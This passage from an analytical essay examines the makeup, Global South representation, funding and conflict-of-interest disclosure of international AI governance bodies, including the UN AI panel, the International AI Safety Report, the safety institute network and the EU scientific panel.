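On the wide definition, 20 of the 40 members are nationals of Global South countries, and 10 to 14 work in one, depending on how Ressa, Dramé, Mateen and Coello Coello are classified. Using the same population baseline as before, the representation ratio is 0.63 by nationality and 0.31 to 0.44 by workplace. Excluding China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates lowers the counts to 16 by nationality and 6 to 10 by workplace.

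Even the lowest workplace ratio on the wide definition, 0.31, is well above the 0.04 for the Safety Report's writing team. The methods differ slightly, because the Safety Report count placed people by their employer's head office. Under that rule, Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft lab in Kenya, would count towards the United States, leaving Africa with two members, Vukosi Marivate in South Africa and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende in Uganda. The UN panel would still be far more widely spread than the writing team.

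The UN's limits restricted members' nationalities much more than where they work. Guterres could add an Iranian, a Latvian and a Senegalese who work at American universities, even though he couldn't have added a third American. The limit of two members per affiliation is also rather loose. Princeton and ETH Zurich each reach it, and together they have more members than the UN page places in all of Africa.

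### What emigration changes

*The Illusion of Inclusion* treats this pattern as a weakness of the panel. Talented people from poorer countries train abroad, and many stay because their home countries lack research money, equipment and secure careers. The panel then appears to represent those countries without including their universities. The author had seen something similar at the nuclear agency, where senior officials came from countries with little nuclear science.

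Envoy's essay goes further and says that more than two-thirds of the panel come from the Global North or have a second nationality there. That is hard to check, because the UN lists only one country per person. It lists 20 members under countries outside the Global South, so for the claim to be true, at least seven of the other 20 would also need a Northern nationality. This is possible, but the essay doesn't name them.

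Kherroubi Garcia calls the shift from Africa a form of brain drain and a sign of the Global North's power over technology, but is less troubled by it, arguing that people don't lose their origins when they move. Someone who has lived in both Senegal and the United States may notice things that a person who has lived in only one would miss.

The biographies give some support to this, though three lines are poor evidence of anyone's concerns. Bissyandé holds a chair in Luxembourg but co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso, and Orji is a fellow of the African Academy of Sciences. Other biographies mention no such link. Dieng's describes research on AI and the natural sciences, and El-Assady's describes work on data visualisation, which a researcher could do in almost any country.

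Emigration matters more for institutions. A member who works in Pretoria or Kampala teaches students there, knows the local officials and sees what happens when a hospital or school tries to use an AI system. A member in New Jersey can keep up with much of this through calls and visits, but probably not all of it. In June 2026 the European Union asked the co-chairs how the panel would take account of research agendas at less well-resourced institutions (*EU Statement*, 2026). That question can't be answered from members' nationalities, and where they work is a better starting point.

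A researcher working in a poorer country can still depend on funding from richer ones. Three panel members are research partners in a programme that Canada's development research agency, IDRC, runs with the British foreign ministry, according to IDRC's *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN’s new expert panel*. Such grants may allow researchers to stay in their home countries.

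The UN could have required members to work in the country or region they were listed under. With over 2,600 applicants, it could probably have filled the seats, though outsiders can't tell how strong the alternatives were. But the rule would have made it harder to balance the panel by gender, because five of the six members who clearly left the Global South to work in the North are women (Dieng, El-Assady, Heidari, Orji and Ottley). The panel has 19 women and 21 men.

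### Employers and disciplines

Twenty-seven members work mainly at universities or academic research institutes, and three at publicly funded research bodies in Australia, China and Singapore. Seven work for companies, if Neznamov is counted as working for Sberbank. The other three are Ressa, Coello Coello and Mateen, who works for PATH, a global health nonprofit. Counting secondary posts would raise the company total, since Tuka Alhanai, a researcher at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus, is also a partner in an AI firm.

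Only one member's entry names a small nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with Ressa, is co-president of LawZero. By contrast, many of the Safety Report's writers come from such nonprofits.

Scientists from large technology companies sit on the UN panel, whereas such companies only review drafts of the Safety Report. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. According to the UN's page, they are Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Nickel at Meta and Savarese at Salesforce. The UN lists them under Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy. Both of the panel's American nationals are academics, so a count by nationality does not show that American companies employ a tenth of the panel.

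Oweke doubts that the panel can keep clear of these companies' influence, and notes that employees have accused some of them of suppressing unfavourable research. The case for including company scientists is that the companies building frontier systems hold much of the knowledge about them. Morse and colleagues had suggested drawing on that knowledge by allowing up to three people with direct industry ties in each working group, but none on the main expert committee. The UN instead requires all members to disclose their interests, and people now disagree about whether that safeguard is adequate.

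The panel is less varied by discipline than by country. Kherroubi Garcia counts two physicists and one person each from philosophy, environmental science, psychology, English, law and medicine, which leaves about 32 in computing and engineering. The count seems to be based on members' degrees, since the member from "English" is presumably Ressa, a journalist. It also doesn't reflect the economics background of Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a former chief economist of the country's sovereign wealth fund.

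Teo's is the only entry that mentions economics, and none mentions labour. This may matter a good deal to poorer countries. Danish (2026) wrote *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* for the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries. Danish asks the panel to work out how much value AI companies extract from the Global South's data, whether AI's economic gains come from replacing workers, who pays for data centres, and how poorer countries can get access to frontier models. These are largely questions for economists. The panel can consult outside experts, but a computer scientist who never left Kenya may be no better placed to answer these questions than one who moved to New Jersey.

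## Who takes part in the safety institutes, the EU's expert panel and the summits?

A host or founding group chooses which governments and organisations take part in summits and institute networks. Britain hosted the first summit, at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), dated the day before the meeting opened, lists 27 other governments, seven multilateral organisations such as UNESCO and the OECD, 46 academic and civil society bodies, and 39 companies and related organisations. It gives no countries for the last two groups, so the table below sorts them by the country of their head office.

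| Head office | Academic and civil society | Companies and related |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 20 |
| United Kingdom | 13 | 9 |
| Canada | 3 | 1 |
| Rest of Europe | 2 | 3 |
| China | 2 | 2 |
| Rest of Asia and Middle East | 2 | 3 |
| Africa | 1 | 1 |
| Latin America | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 39 |

American and British organisations make up three-quarters of the 85. Nine come from the Global South on the wide definition, but only three do without China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates: the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, and Rise Networks, a Nigerian technology firm. The governments were more varied. Eleven of the 27 were from the Global South, though Brazil was the only one from Latin America and India the only one from South Asia.

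A few of these classifications are debatable. Real ML, a small research group, is listed here as American. Google DeepMind is listed as British because its head office is in London, although an American company owns it. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* counted 40 industry bodies rather than 39, but also found 20 with American headquarters. The University of Oxford appears three times, once under its own name and twice through its institutes, and Stanford appears twice. Merging these entries would barely change the shares.

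The sector labels are less precise than the country labels. The British government listed its own research funding agency under academia and civil society, along with Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, appears under industry.

The list also records who was expected at the summit, not necessarily who came. Britain had said that the Safety Report's advisory panel would consist of representatives from countries at the summit, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*. Chile and Mexico both have seats on the panel but are not on the list.

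### Why the first summit was small

The organisers said in a government statement that they wanted a small number of guests "who have already done thinking in this area", and they never promised a representative meeting. Sebastián Lehuedé, then a researcher at Cambridge, quoted the statement in a blog post that week and concluded that representation had never been a goal.

The test is less neutral than it sounds, because it depends on what counts as "this area". The summit's themes were misuse and loss of control, but some people in Chile had thought a good deal about other dangers of AI. Lehuedé belonged to a state-funded group at three Chilean universities. Nobody in the group studied rogue AI, and almost half the members worked on environmental questions such as data centres. In Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, residents were fighting a planned Google data centre that was expected to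 use 169 litres of water a second during a severe drought.

More than 100 trade unions and civil society organisations made a similar complaint in an open letter reported by Computer Weekly. They called the summit a "missed opportunity" that excluded workers, gave big technology firms too large a role and focused on speculative risks. The guest list includes no trade unions, which supports the point about workers. But it does include the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, all known for work on harms that AI is already causing. It is hard to tell how much these groups influenced the discussion, because the organisers kept the press out of the roundtables.

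Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative on AI, defended the event by pointing out that in the ten weeks after announcing it, the organisers had persuaded China to come and 28 countries and the European Union to sign a joint declaration. Keeping the number of governments down probably helped, but it doesn't explain why American institutions, which didn't have to sign anything, got 22 of the 46 academic and civil society places.

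Later summits drew more governments. At New Delhi, Quintin Chou-Lambert of the UN's digital technology office said that over 100 countries now engage in the discussions, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Tracking the American and British share of the other guests through Seoul, Paris and New Delhi would require a full list of attending organisations from each host, like the one Britain published. The number of countries can't show that share, because it counts Rwanda and the United States equally and leaves out companies and institutes.

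### Where the figure of 118 excluded countries comes from

Critics of this kind of meeting often cite a figure from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a UN advisory body that António Guterres set up in 2023. The body checked which of the 193 UN member states were party to each of seven "prominent, non-United Nations AI initiatives". Seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none. The 118 were 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe, with none in the UN's Western group.

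The seven initiatives were:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

The seven countries that were party to every initiative are the G7 members. Including the G7 statement made this first result almost certain, because only G7 members could be party to that statement. The initiatives also aren't independent of one another. Bletchley and Seoul were successive meetings in one series, and the G7 countries all belong to the G20 and the OECD.

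The figure of 118 depends on the advisory body's decision, stated in a footnote, to exclude UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, so counting every member state as a party to them would have reduced the figure to zero.

Regional agreements matter too. The body counted the Council of Europe's drafting group, which is how Andorra and San Marino come to be among the participants, but it counted no equivalent from Africa or Latin America. The African Union released a continental AI strategy in July 2024, informed by dozens of experts from across the continent, as Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe. Adding it would take all 48 African states out of the 118. Lehuedé mentions an agreement that 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries signed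 in October 2023 to give the region a common voice on AI. Since only eight countries in the region were party to any of the seven initiatives, at least 12 of those 20 must be among the 118. With both agreements added, the number of countries left out would be at most

$$118 - 48 - 12 = 58.$$

The selection is defensible. The body wanted to know who takes part in groups that aren't open to every country, and a resolution approved by all 193 states is poor evidence of who shaped it. Countries outside Europe can join the Council of Europe's convention, and several helped to draft it, whereas a continental strategy is closed to countries outside the continent. But the body was also arguing for new UN forums, and leaving out the UN's own initiatives helped that argument. The figure is good evidence that the same rich countries join one group after another, but much weaker evidence that 118 countries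 have had no part in governing AI.

The figure is also for 2024. In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Ethiopia, one of the 118, is a founding member. The same month, the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva became the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

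### The network of safety institutes

The Seoul summit also led to a much smaller group, the network of safety institutes, which Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched there in May 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reconstructs how its members were chosen. Ten countries and the European Union had signed a statement at Seoul on the science of AI safety, which became the network's founding document. The list of members that Raimondo and Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, announced in September differed slightly from the list of signatories. It added Kenya, which had not signed, and left out Germany and Italy, which had.

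The founding statement set no rules for leadership or voting, and that autumn it was still undecided whether other countries could join. The members have not changed since. In July 2026 UK AISI listed Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU, while France also has its own seat. China, India and Brazil are not members, and Kenya is the only African member.

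People disagree about how many of the network's ten members come from the Global South. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, count two, Kenya and Singapore. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, counts only Kenya. In New Delhi, Thigo also said that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies". By that definition, most of the network's members would be in the Global South.

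Technical capacity can't have been the only condition for entry. Shortly before the network's first meeting, neither Kenya nor Australia had said clearly whether it would set up an institute. A year later, Africa still had no dedicated AI safety institute, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025). The network can include countries without an institute because its mission statement also allows "government mandated offices".

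CSIS recommended stricter rules under which new members would have to show a minimum of expertise. Members that contributed more money, time and staff would have more say, which would probably put the United States and Britain in charge. The paper, which Microsoft funded, argues that a larger and less expert group would move slowly and agree on little. The expertise test would shut out most of Africa for years, since only 27 per cent of the states that Segun and colleagues assessed showed any concrete activity on AI safety or reliability. CSIS grants that developing countries might notice risks that the current members and their companies have missed, and it suggests partnerships for countries that fall short of the minimum.

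Nationality is a better guide to members' interests here than on the UN panel, whose members serve in a personal capacity. The institutes are arms of government and can openly represent national interests. The American one will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). Members have equal seats but very unequal resources. In 2024 CSIS put the British institute's budget at about £50 million a year, compared with around $10 million for most members. The established institutes had 20 to 30 staff each.

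The previous employers of those staff are harder to establish. The network's membership lists name institutes rather than people, so anyone counting staff by previous employer has to look up individual careers. Such a count would be useful because the institutes test companies' models, often before release, and rely on the companies for access. They have also opened offices in San Francisco and other cities where AI talent is concentrated. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports a criticism that the first institutes' relationship with industry, though productive, may affect their impartiality. A tester who has worked at a frontier developer knows where a model's weaknesses are likely to be, but may also hope to work there again.

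### A misattributed report and a rival network

Galdon Clavell and Magaard also mistakenly describe the International AI Safety Report as the institute network's first report. The British government commissioned the report in November 2023, a year before the network's first meeting, and Bengio's team had published the interim edition by May 2024. The two are easy to confuse because the UK AI Security Institute belongs to the network and supplies most of the report's secretariat. But a reader who accepted this description would look for the report's makeup in a list of ten governments and miss the people who wrote it.

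The slip barely affects their main argument that the institutes examine frontier models and have no mandate to check AI systems already in use. Other auditors do that in richer countries, but nobody does in most of the Global South. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of deployed systems in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. If they are right, giving Nigeria or Peru a seat in the network would change little unless the institutes also changed what they test. Their own organisation, Eticas, does such audits and stands to gain from demand for them, but the gap they describe would still be large if they had somewhat overstated it.

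A group of research organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The summit programme described it as an AI safety research network. Digital Watch lists the founders as Digital Futures Lab in India, the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that civil society groups can do some of the work instead.

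The network's first projects are tests of AI models in many languages, a classification of gender-related harms, guidance for governments buying AI systems, better evaluation methods, and a study of health information tools. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what English-language testing can miss. In some African languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates as "thrown away water", and a health chatbot that took it literally could overlook an emergency.

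The new network has no government members, so its findings have no official route into policy. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, pointed out that similar networks were starting in Africa, in China and through the UN, and asked them to coordinate.

### The EU's panel of sixty

Unlike the institute network, the EU's scientific panel has written rules on who may join. Of the 60 members on the European Commission's list, 49 are nationals of EU countries or the EU's three associated countries, one more than the four-fifths minimum. All 27 member states have at least one member, and Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have the maximum of three. Among the associated countries, Iceland and Norway have one each and Liechtenstein has none. The other 11 members are two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one person each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland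 and Ukraine.

The panel advises the EU's own enforcers, so the EU's population is a more sensible baseline than the world's. Even by that measure, the panel is far from proportional, because every country with a suitable applicant gets a seat, a rule presumably meant to protect small states. Germany has about 19 per cent of the EU's people and three of the 47 seats held by EU nationals, a representation ratio of about 0.3. Malta's single seat gives it a ratio of about 18.

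The quotas are based on citizenship, and many members have moved abroad. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, names the employers of the ten panel members affiliated with it. Five of the ten work outside the country listed for them. Alessandro Abate, an Italian, is at Oxford. Sahar Abdelnabi and Zhijing Jin, the panel's only members from the Global South even under the wide definition, are at institutes in Germany and at the University of Toronto. These ten aren't a random sample, since researchers in an international network may well move more than others. But there are cases outside this group too, such as Mantas Mazeika, one of the two Lithuanians, who works for the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit (CAIS, 2026).

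Three members of the EU's panel, including its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, are at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, and two more used to be, according to the University of Cambridge. Britain has left the EU, but the Commission lists the five under Ireland, Italy, Spain, Austria and Finland. The UN's limit of two members per affiliation would have kept at least one of the three current members off, but the EU has no such limit. The panel's range of training and professional contacts may therefore be narrower than its 37 nationalities imply, though none of this breaks the rules or suggests that the five are poorly qualified.

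Some people sit on more than one body. Bengio, one of the two Canadians here, also chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so adding up the rosters to count the experts who define AI risk would count him three times.

The EU's panel has stricter rules on company ties than the UN's. During their two-year term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce employees on the UN panel would be ineligible. Most of the EU's experts are academics, according to the Commission, and the rest come from public bodies, independent research or civil society. Companies instead have places on an Advisory Forum, which has 174 members from industry, academia and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*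 (2026). The forum advises on the AI Act more broadly, but only the panel can issue alerts about dangerous models.

Before the Commission made its choice, Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, warned against applying the rule too rigidly. Zenner argued in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Tech Policy Press) that the best researchers often have some link with industry, such as a research grant or a contract to test a model for weaknesses. In Zenner's view, these links need not matter if enough members have none and the panel is impartial as a group. Zenner also wanted members in their twenties and thirties who were working on frontier AI, rather than "a panel of retirees".

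The regulation allows much of this. It doesn't bar people who used to work at an AI company, and it rules out only contracts that could affect a member's independence. For other ties, it relies on disclosure. Members must declare any interest that people might reasonably think compromises them, including the interests of close family, and the Commission must publish the declarations. If a donor with money in an AI company gave a grant to a member's university or nonprofit, the member would have to declare it but could keep the seat.

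## Who pays for these bodies and for their members' work?

Money can reach an expert on these bodies in three ways. Someone pays for the body itself, including its staff and meetings. Someone pays the expert's employer, through grants, contracts or fees. The expert may also have a personal stake, such as shares in an AI company, consulting income or the prospect of a job. Arguments about funding often don't distinguish between these three, though each could bias different things.

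A donor to the body can affect whether it survives, how many staff it has and what it studies, but has little control over any particular finding, especially when the members are unpaid. An employer's funders have more influence over which subjects an expert has spent years on, and therefore over which dangers the expert knows best. An expert's own financial interests create the most direct incentive, because a shareholder can gain or lose from what a panel concludes about a company. But those interests are unlikely to explain the choice of headings in a whole report unless many of the writers have similar stakes.

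### Public money for the Safety Report

Britain pays for the International AI Safety Report. In August 2024, three months after the interim edition came out, the UK government awarded without competition a £200,000 contract for the first report to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. For the 2026 edition the price rose to £720,000, again without competition, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *International Resource* (2025). The department confirmed the award in May 2025, for work from June to the following March.

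The contract covers finding, employing and paying the specialists who write the report, as well as designers, proofreaders and copy-editors. If Mila had split the money equally among the 33 writers, each would have received about £22,000. The true average must be lower because the money also paid the other staff. The secretariat at the UK AI Security Institute presumably costs extra.

Sums like these are unlikely to change a professor's opinion, but how the money is paid may matter more. The department chose Mila because it wanted the writers to be accountable to Bengio as chair, and it said that hiring them through his institute created "a direct link". This keeps British officials at a distance from the writers. But a writer who disagrees with Bengio is disagreeing with the person who selected the team, has the final say on the draft and founded the institute that issues the contracts.

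Britain's influence is mostly over future editions of the report. Ministers appoint the chair directly, and the extension for the 2026 edition was for 12 months. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, an essay on Bengio's overlapping roles, found no record of a renewal after March 2026. A government that disliked one edition could seek a different chair for the next, or stop paying. Nothing on record suggests that this possibility softened the text.

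### The UN panel's four donors

The UN panel has four named donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that, as of July 2026, the panel's report gave no amounts or conditions and didn't separate cash from help in kind. Half the panel's members are nationals of Global South countries, but none of its named donors is from one. Tucker and colleagues find this awkward for a body that warns about the concentration of AI power in a few rich economies and firms.

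Because members serve without pay, the donations presumably go on staff, meetings and travel, so any influence donors have would tend to pass through the secretariat. The UN says its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. It says the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work but can give "substantive support" when the panel asks.

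According to Oweke's account for the Council on Foreign Relations, governments had been unwilling to give the job to that office and had preferred to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. Oweke describes agencies competing for shrinking donations, sometimes by lobbying governments for a larger mandate or by interpreting the rules to suit themselves. An office competing for donations has reasons to keep donors happy, even if no donor ever speaks to a panel member.

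The Omidyar Network, the panel's private donor, has a financial interest in a company whose models fall within the panel's remit. It announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a disclosure by the *Guardian*, which also has a funding relationship with Omidyar. *The Guardian's funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026), published by the conservative American site BizPac Review, quotes the disclosure and objects that it leaves out the size of the investment. Only a large holding would be likely to matter to a philanthropy this big.

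### Grants to the writers' employers

Twelve of the Safety Report's 33 writers work for a total of 11 nonprofits or small research organisations. Unlike a short contract from Mila, grants to these organisations can pay for much of a writer's regular work.

One of the 11, Epoch AI, studies trends in AI and employs the writer Anson Ho. Its *Funders* page lists five grants, totaling $34.6 million, from Coefficient Giving, the American foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, between March 2025 and October 2026. The largest, $22.7 million, is dated October 2026, eight months after the second edition of the Safety Report appeared, so it can't have paid for work on that edition. An $8.5 million grant from April 2025 is more relevant because it came shortly before the writing began.

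One employer can't represent the other ten, which range from general think tanks to a group in Beijing. Anyone doing a full count would have to search the funders' databases for each organisation, date every grant, and state whether they were counting employers or writers, since Forethought employs two of the writers.

There are better figures for how concentrated this kind of funding is. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives estimates for the main donors. These are the first seven in its table, in millions of dollars:

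| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 535 | 1,770 |

Coefficient Giving supplied 75 per cent of the seven funders' total in 2025 and should supply 56 per cent in 2026. The total excludes government programmes and companies' own research on AI safety, and it may count some money twice because funders give to one another's projects. Still, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving turned down in 2025 would have found few other donors of comparable size.

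The field should depend less on its dominant donor, Coefficient Giving, in 2026. The third-largest funder on the list is the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The foundation gave nothing in 2025 and is expected to give $250 million in 2026. But a research group that switched from Coefficient Giving to the OpenAI Foundation would become more dependent on an AI developer.

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has several of the same backers. It started in June 2025 with $30 million from donors including one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisations and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). Zeff (2025), in *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety lab*, also names Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, as donors. LawZero said a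 later grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total to over $35 million.

LawZero also has British public money. The UK AI Security Institute runs a research fund called the Alignment Project, which had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic partners by February 2026. The fund awarded LawZero up to £697,756 over 21 months for work that Bengio leads. Bengio also sits on the fund's expert advisory board. Kahl recounts that when the government was asked about this in the House of Lords, it said the board has no role in choosing who gets grants. The answer didn't cover what interests the board's members had declared or whether anyone had stepped aside.

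Kahl accuses nobody of wrongdoing and notes that the grant goes to the organisation, not to Bengio. He objects that contracts and grant applications are reviewed separately, and that nobody has shown that the reviewers considered how Bengio's roles combine. Including the two Mila contracts, Britain has committed up to about £1.6 million to organisations that Bengio founded. Each payment has a sensible explanation, and the government announced the LawZero project openly. Bengio still has several relationships with the same government institute, which supplies most of his report's secretariat, funds his nonprofit's research and takes his advice.

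### Company money in universities

University researchers are the largest group among the Safety Report's writers and on the UN and EU panels, so company funding of universities could matter more than grants to nonprofits. Oweke writes that industry's heavy funding of AI research skews it towards commercial applications and away from work on AI's effects on society. This fits what Strauss and colleagues found in companies' own publications. Oweke adds that governments widely agreed that the UN panel needed protection from large technology companies.

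The influence of company money is hard to measure. One lab at Stanford Graduate School of Business illustrates why, though it employs nobody on the rosters. Its *Funders* page lists Microsoft Research and cloud-computing credits from Amazon alongside the National Science Foundation, the US Navy's research office, the World Bank and Schmidt Sciences. The lab says it accepts only donations that preserve its independence, but doesn't give amounts. A survey of academics who had "taken company money" would have to include this lab, and would count some free computing time the same as a professorship fully funded by a company.

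Schmidt's philanthropy supports both this university lab and Bengio's nonprofit. A count by sector would put their staff in different categories, so a panel with members from both would look more varied than its funding is.

### Salaries, shares and the next job

Four UN panel members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. They have an obvious personal stake, because their employers have an interest in the panel's findings and pay their salaries. Other personal ties are harder to see and can change while someone is serving.

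British officials dealt with one such potential conflict of interest in 2026. Matt Clifford, who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the state research funder that employs one of the Safety Report's writers. On 31 July officials learned that he intended to take a job at Anthropic. In August, according to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026), they agreed that Clifford would step aside from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and would not use the agency's information to the company's advantage.

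After the news became public in September, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest". Clifford resigned within days but agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. Until then, the agency could not form a partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the ministry every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. These events came after the second Safety Report was published, so they did not affect its text.

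Recusal suits an agency that decides on grants one at a time, but it works less well for a panel that writes one report on AI as a whole. A Google DeepMind scientist who stepped aside from every finding that might affect Google would miss most discussions of frontier AI. A panel therefore has to choose between barring such people, as the EU does, and letting them take part while telling readers about the tie.

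### The Byline Times allegation

In September 2026 the British newspaper *Byline Times* published an investigation of the UN panel's funding ties, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). It alleged that the panel has "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

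Public information confirms that such links exist. The Omidyar Network supports the panel and owns Anthropic shares. Some backers of LawZero, where the panel's co-chair works, have also funded AI developers. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, Schmidt joined that round, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit.

These links are weaker than a salary from Anthropic would be. Bengio doesn't own Tallinn's shares, and LawZero is a nonprofit with no shareholders. LawZero does have a remote interest in its donors' wealth, because donors whose investments do well have more to give. The links don't show that any donor asked for a particular finding or that any member supplied one.

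An acknowledgement of conflicts also proves less than readers might infer from the headline. A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias someone's judgement, whether or not it does, and it would be remarkable if none of the 40 prominent AI researchers on a panel had one. The UN requires members to disclose such ties. According to Kahl, who presents the panel as a good example of handling conflicts, the UN also assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal. If so, the UN would have known of some conflicts from the start. Readers still need to know what the conflicts were and which discussions, if any, the members missed.

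### What members have to declare

Tucker and colleagues examine the same panel as Kahl but are much less satisfied, because they ask what the public can see. They compare the panel with three older bodies: the European Medicines Agency, the World Health Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The table shows their comparison and adds the EU's AI panel and the Safety Report.

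| Body | Who declares or checks | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Each expert fills in a form | The individual forms, in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | Members disclose their interests | Disclosure ahead of meetings and reports |
| Climate panel | Members disclose confidentially, and a standing committee reviews the forms | Not the individual disclosures |
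| EU AI panel | Members declare their own and close family's interests | The declarations, which the Commission must publish |
| UN AI panel | Members disclose financial, professional and personal interests | No individual declarations as of July 2026 |
| Safety Report | The British government assessed conflicts for the Mila contract | Confirmation that an assessment exists |

The UN panel's practice is closest to the climate panel's, where individual disclosures are also confidential. But the climate panel has a standing committee to review them, and governments decided on its conflict-of-interest policy. The resolution that set up the AI panel didn't specify who would write such rules, because governments couldn't agree on detailed ones. Oweke counts this among the consequences of adopting a vague text. Governments from the North fought successfully to keep other governments out of the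 panel's work, and as a result no outside body is clearly responsible for policing its members' interests.

The information missing for the Safety Report concerns its contract. When asked in the House of Lords to publish the conflict-of-interest assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law requires only confirmation that officials had carried one out. The report's roster lists employers but not grants, shares or consulting.

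Tucker and colleagues say plainly that the gaps at the UN are "not evidence of capture". They make five proposals, three for the panel and two for the UN's members and staff:

- The panel should publish its method for weighing evidence, setting priorities and deciding when members disagree.
- It should publish meeting summaries, the evidence it receives and its replies to expert comments.
- It should set out competing views instead of smoothing them into a consensus.
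- The UN should publish every member's declaration, along with the amounts and conditions of donations, and a standing committee should manage conflicts under rules on recusal.
- Donors should pay into a common or ring-fenced fund, and a firewall should separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

Publishing the declarations and the size of each donation would cost little, and the European Medicines Agency shows that publishing declarations is practical. The common fund would stop donors from tying money to a particular study, but it would be harder to get because some governments may give only if they can choose what to support. Publishing disagreements may do the most to reveal influence, because readers could check whether members with a certain tie kept taking the same side.

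Calls for more disclosure extend beyond the UN. In Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat*, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology asks for conflict-of-interest declarations both in rule-making and in research on AI's effects on society. (Dobbe was also an informal reviewer of the 2026 Safety Report.)

### From funding to content

Even if every grant and shareholding were public, it would be difficult to tell what effect the money had. Tucker and colleagues observe that the UN panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. They don't question those members' integrity, and a shared emphasis can arise without pressure from anyone.

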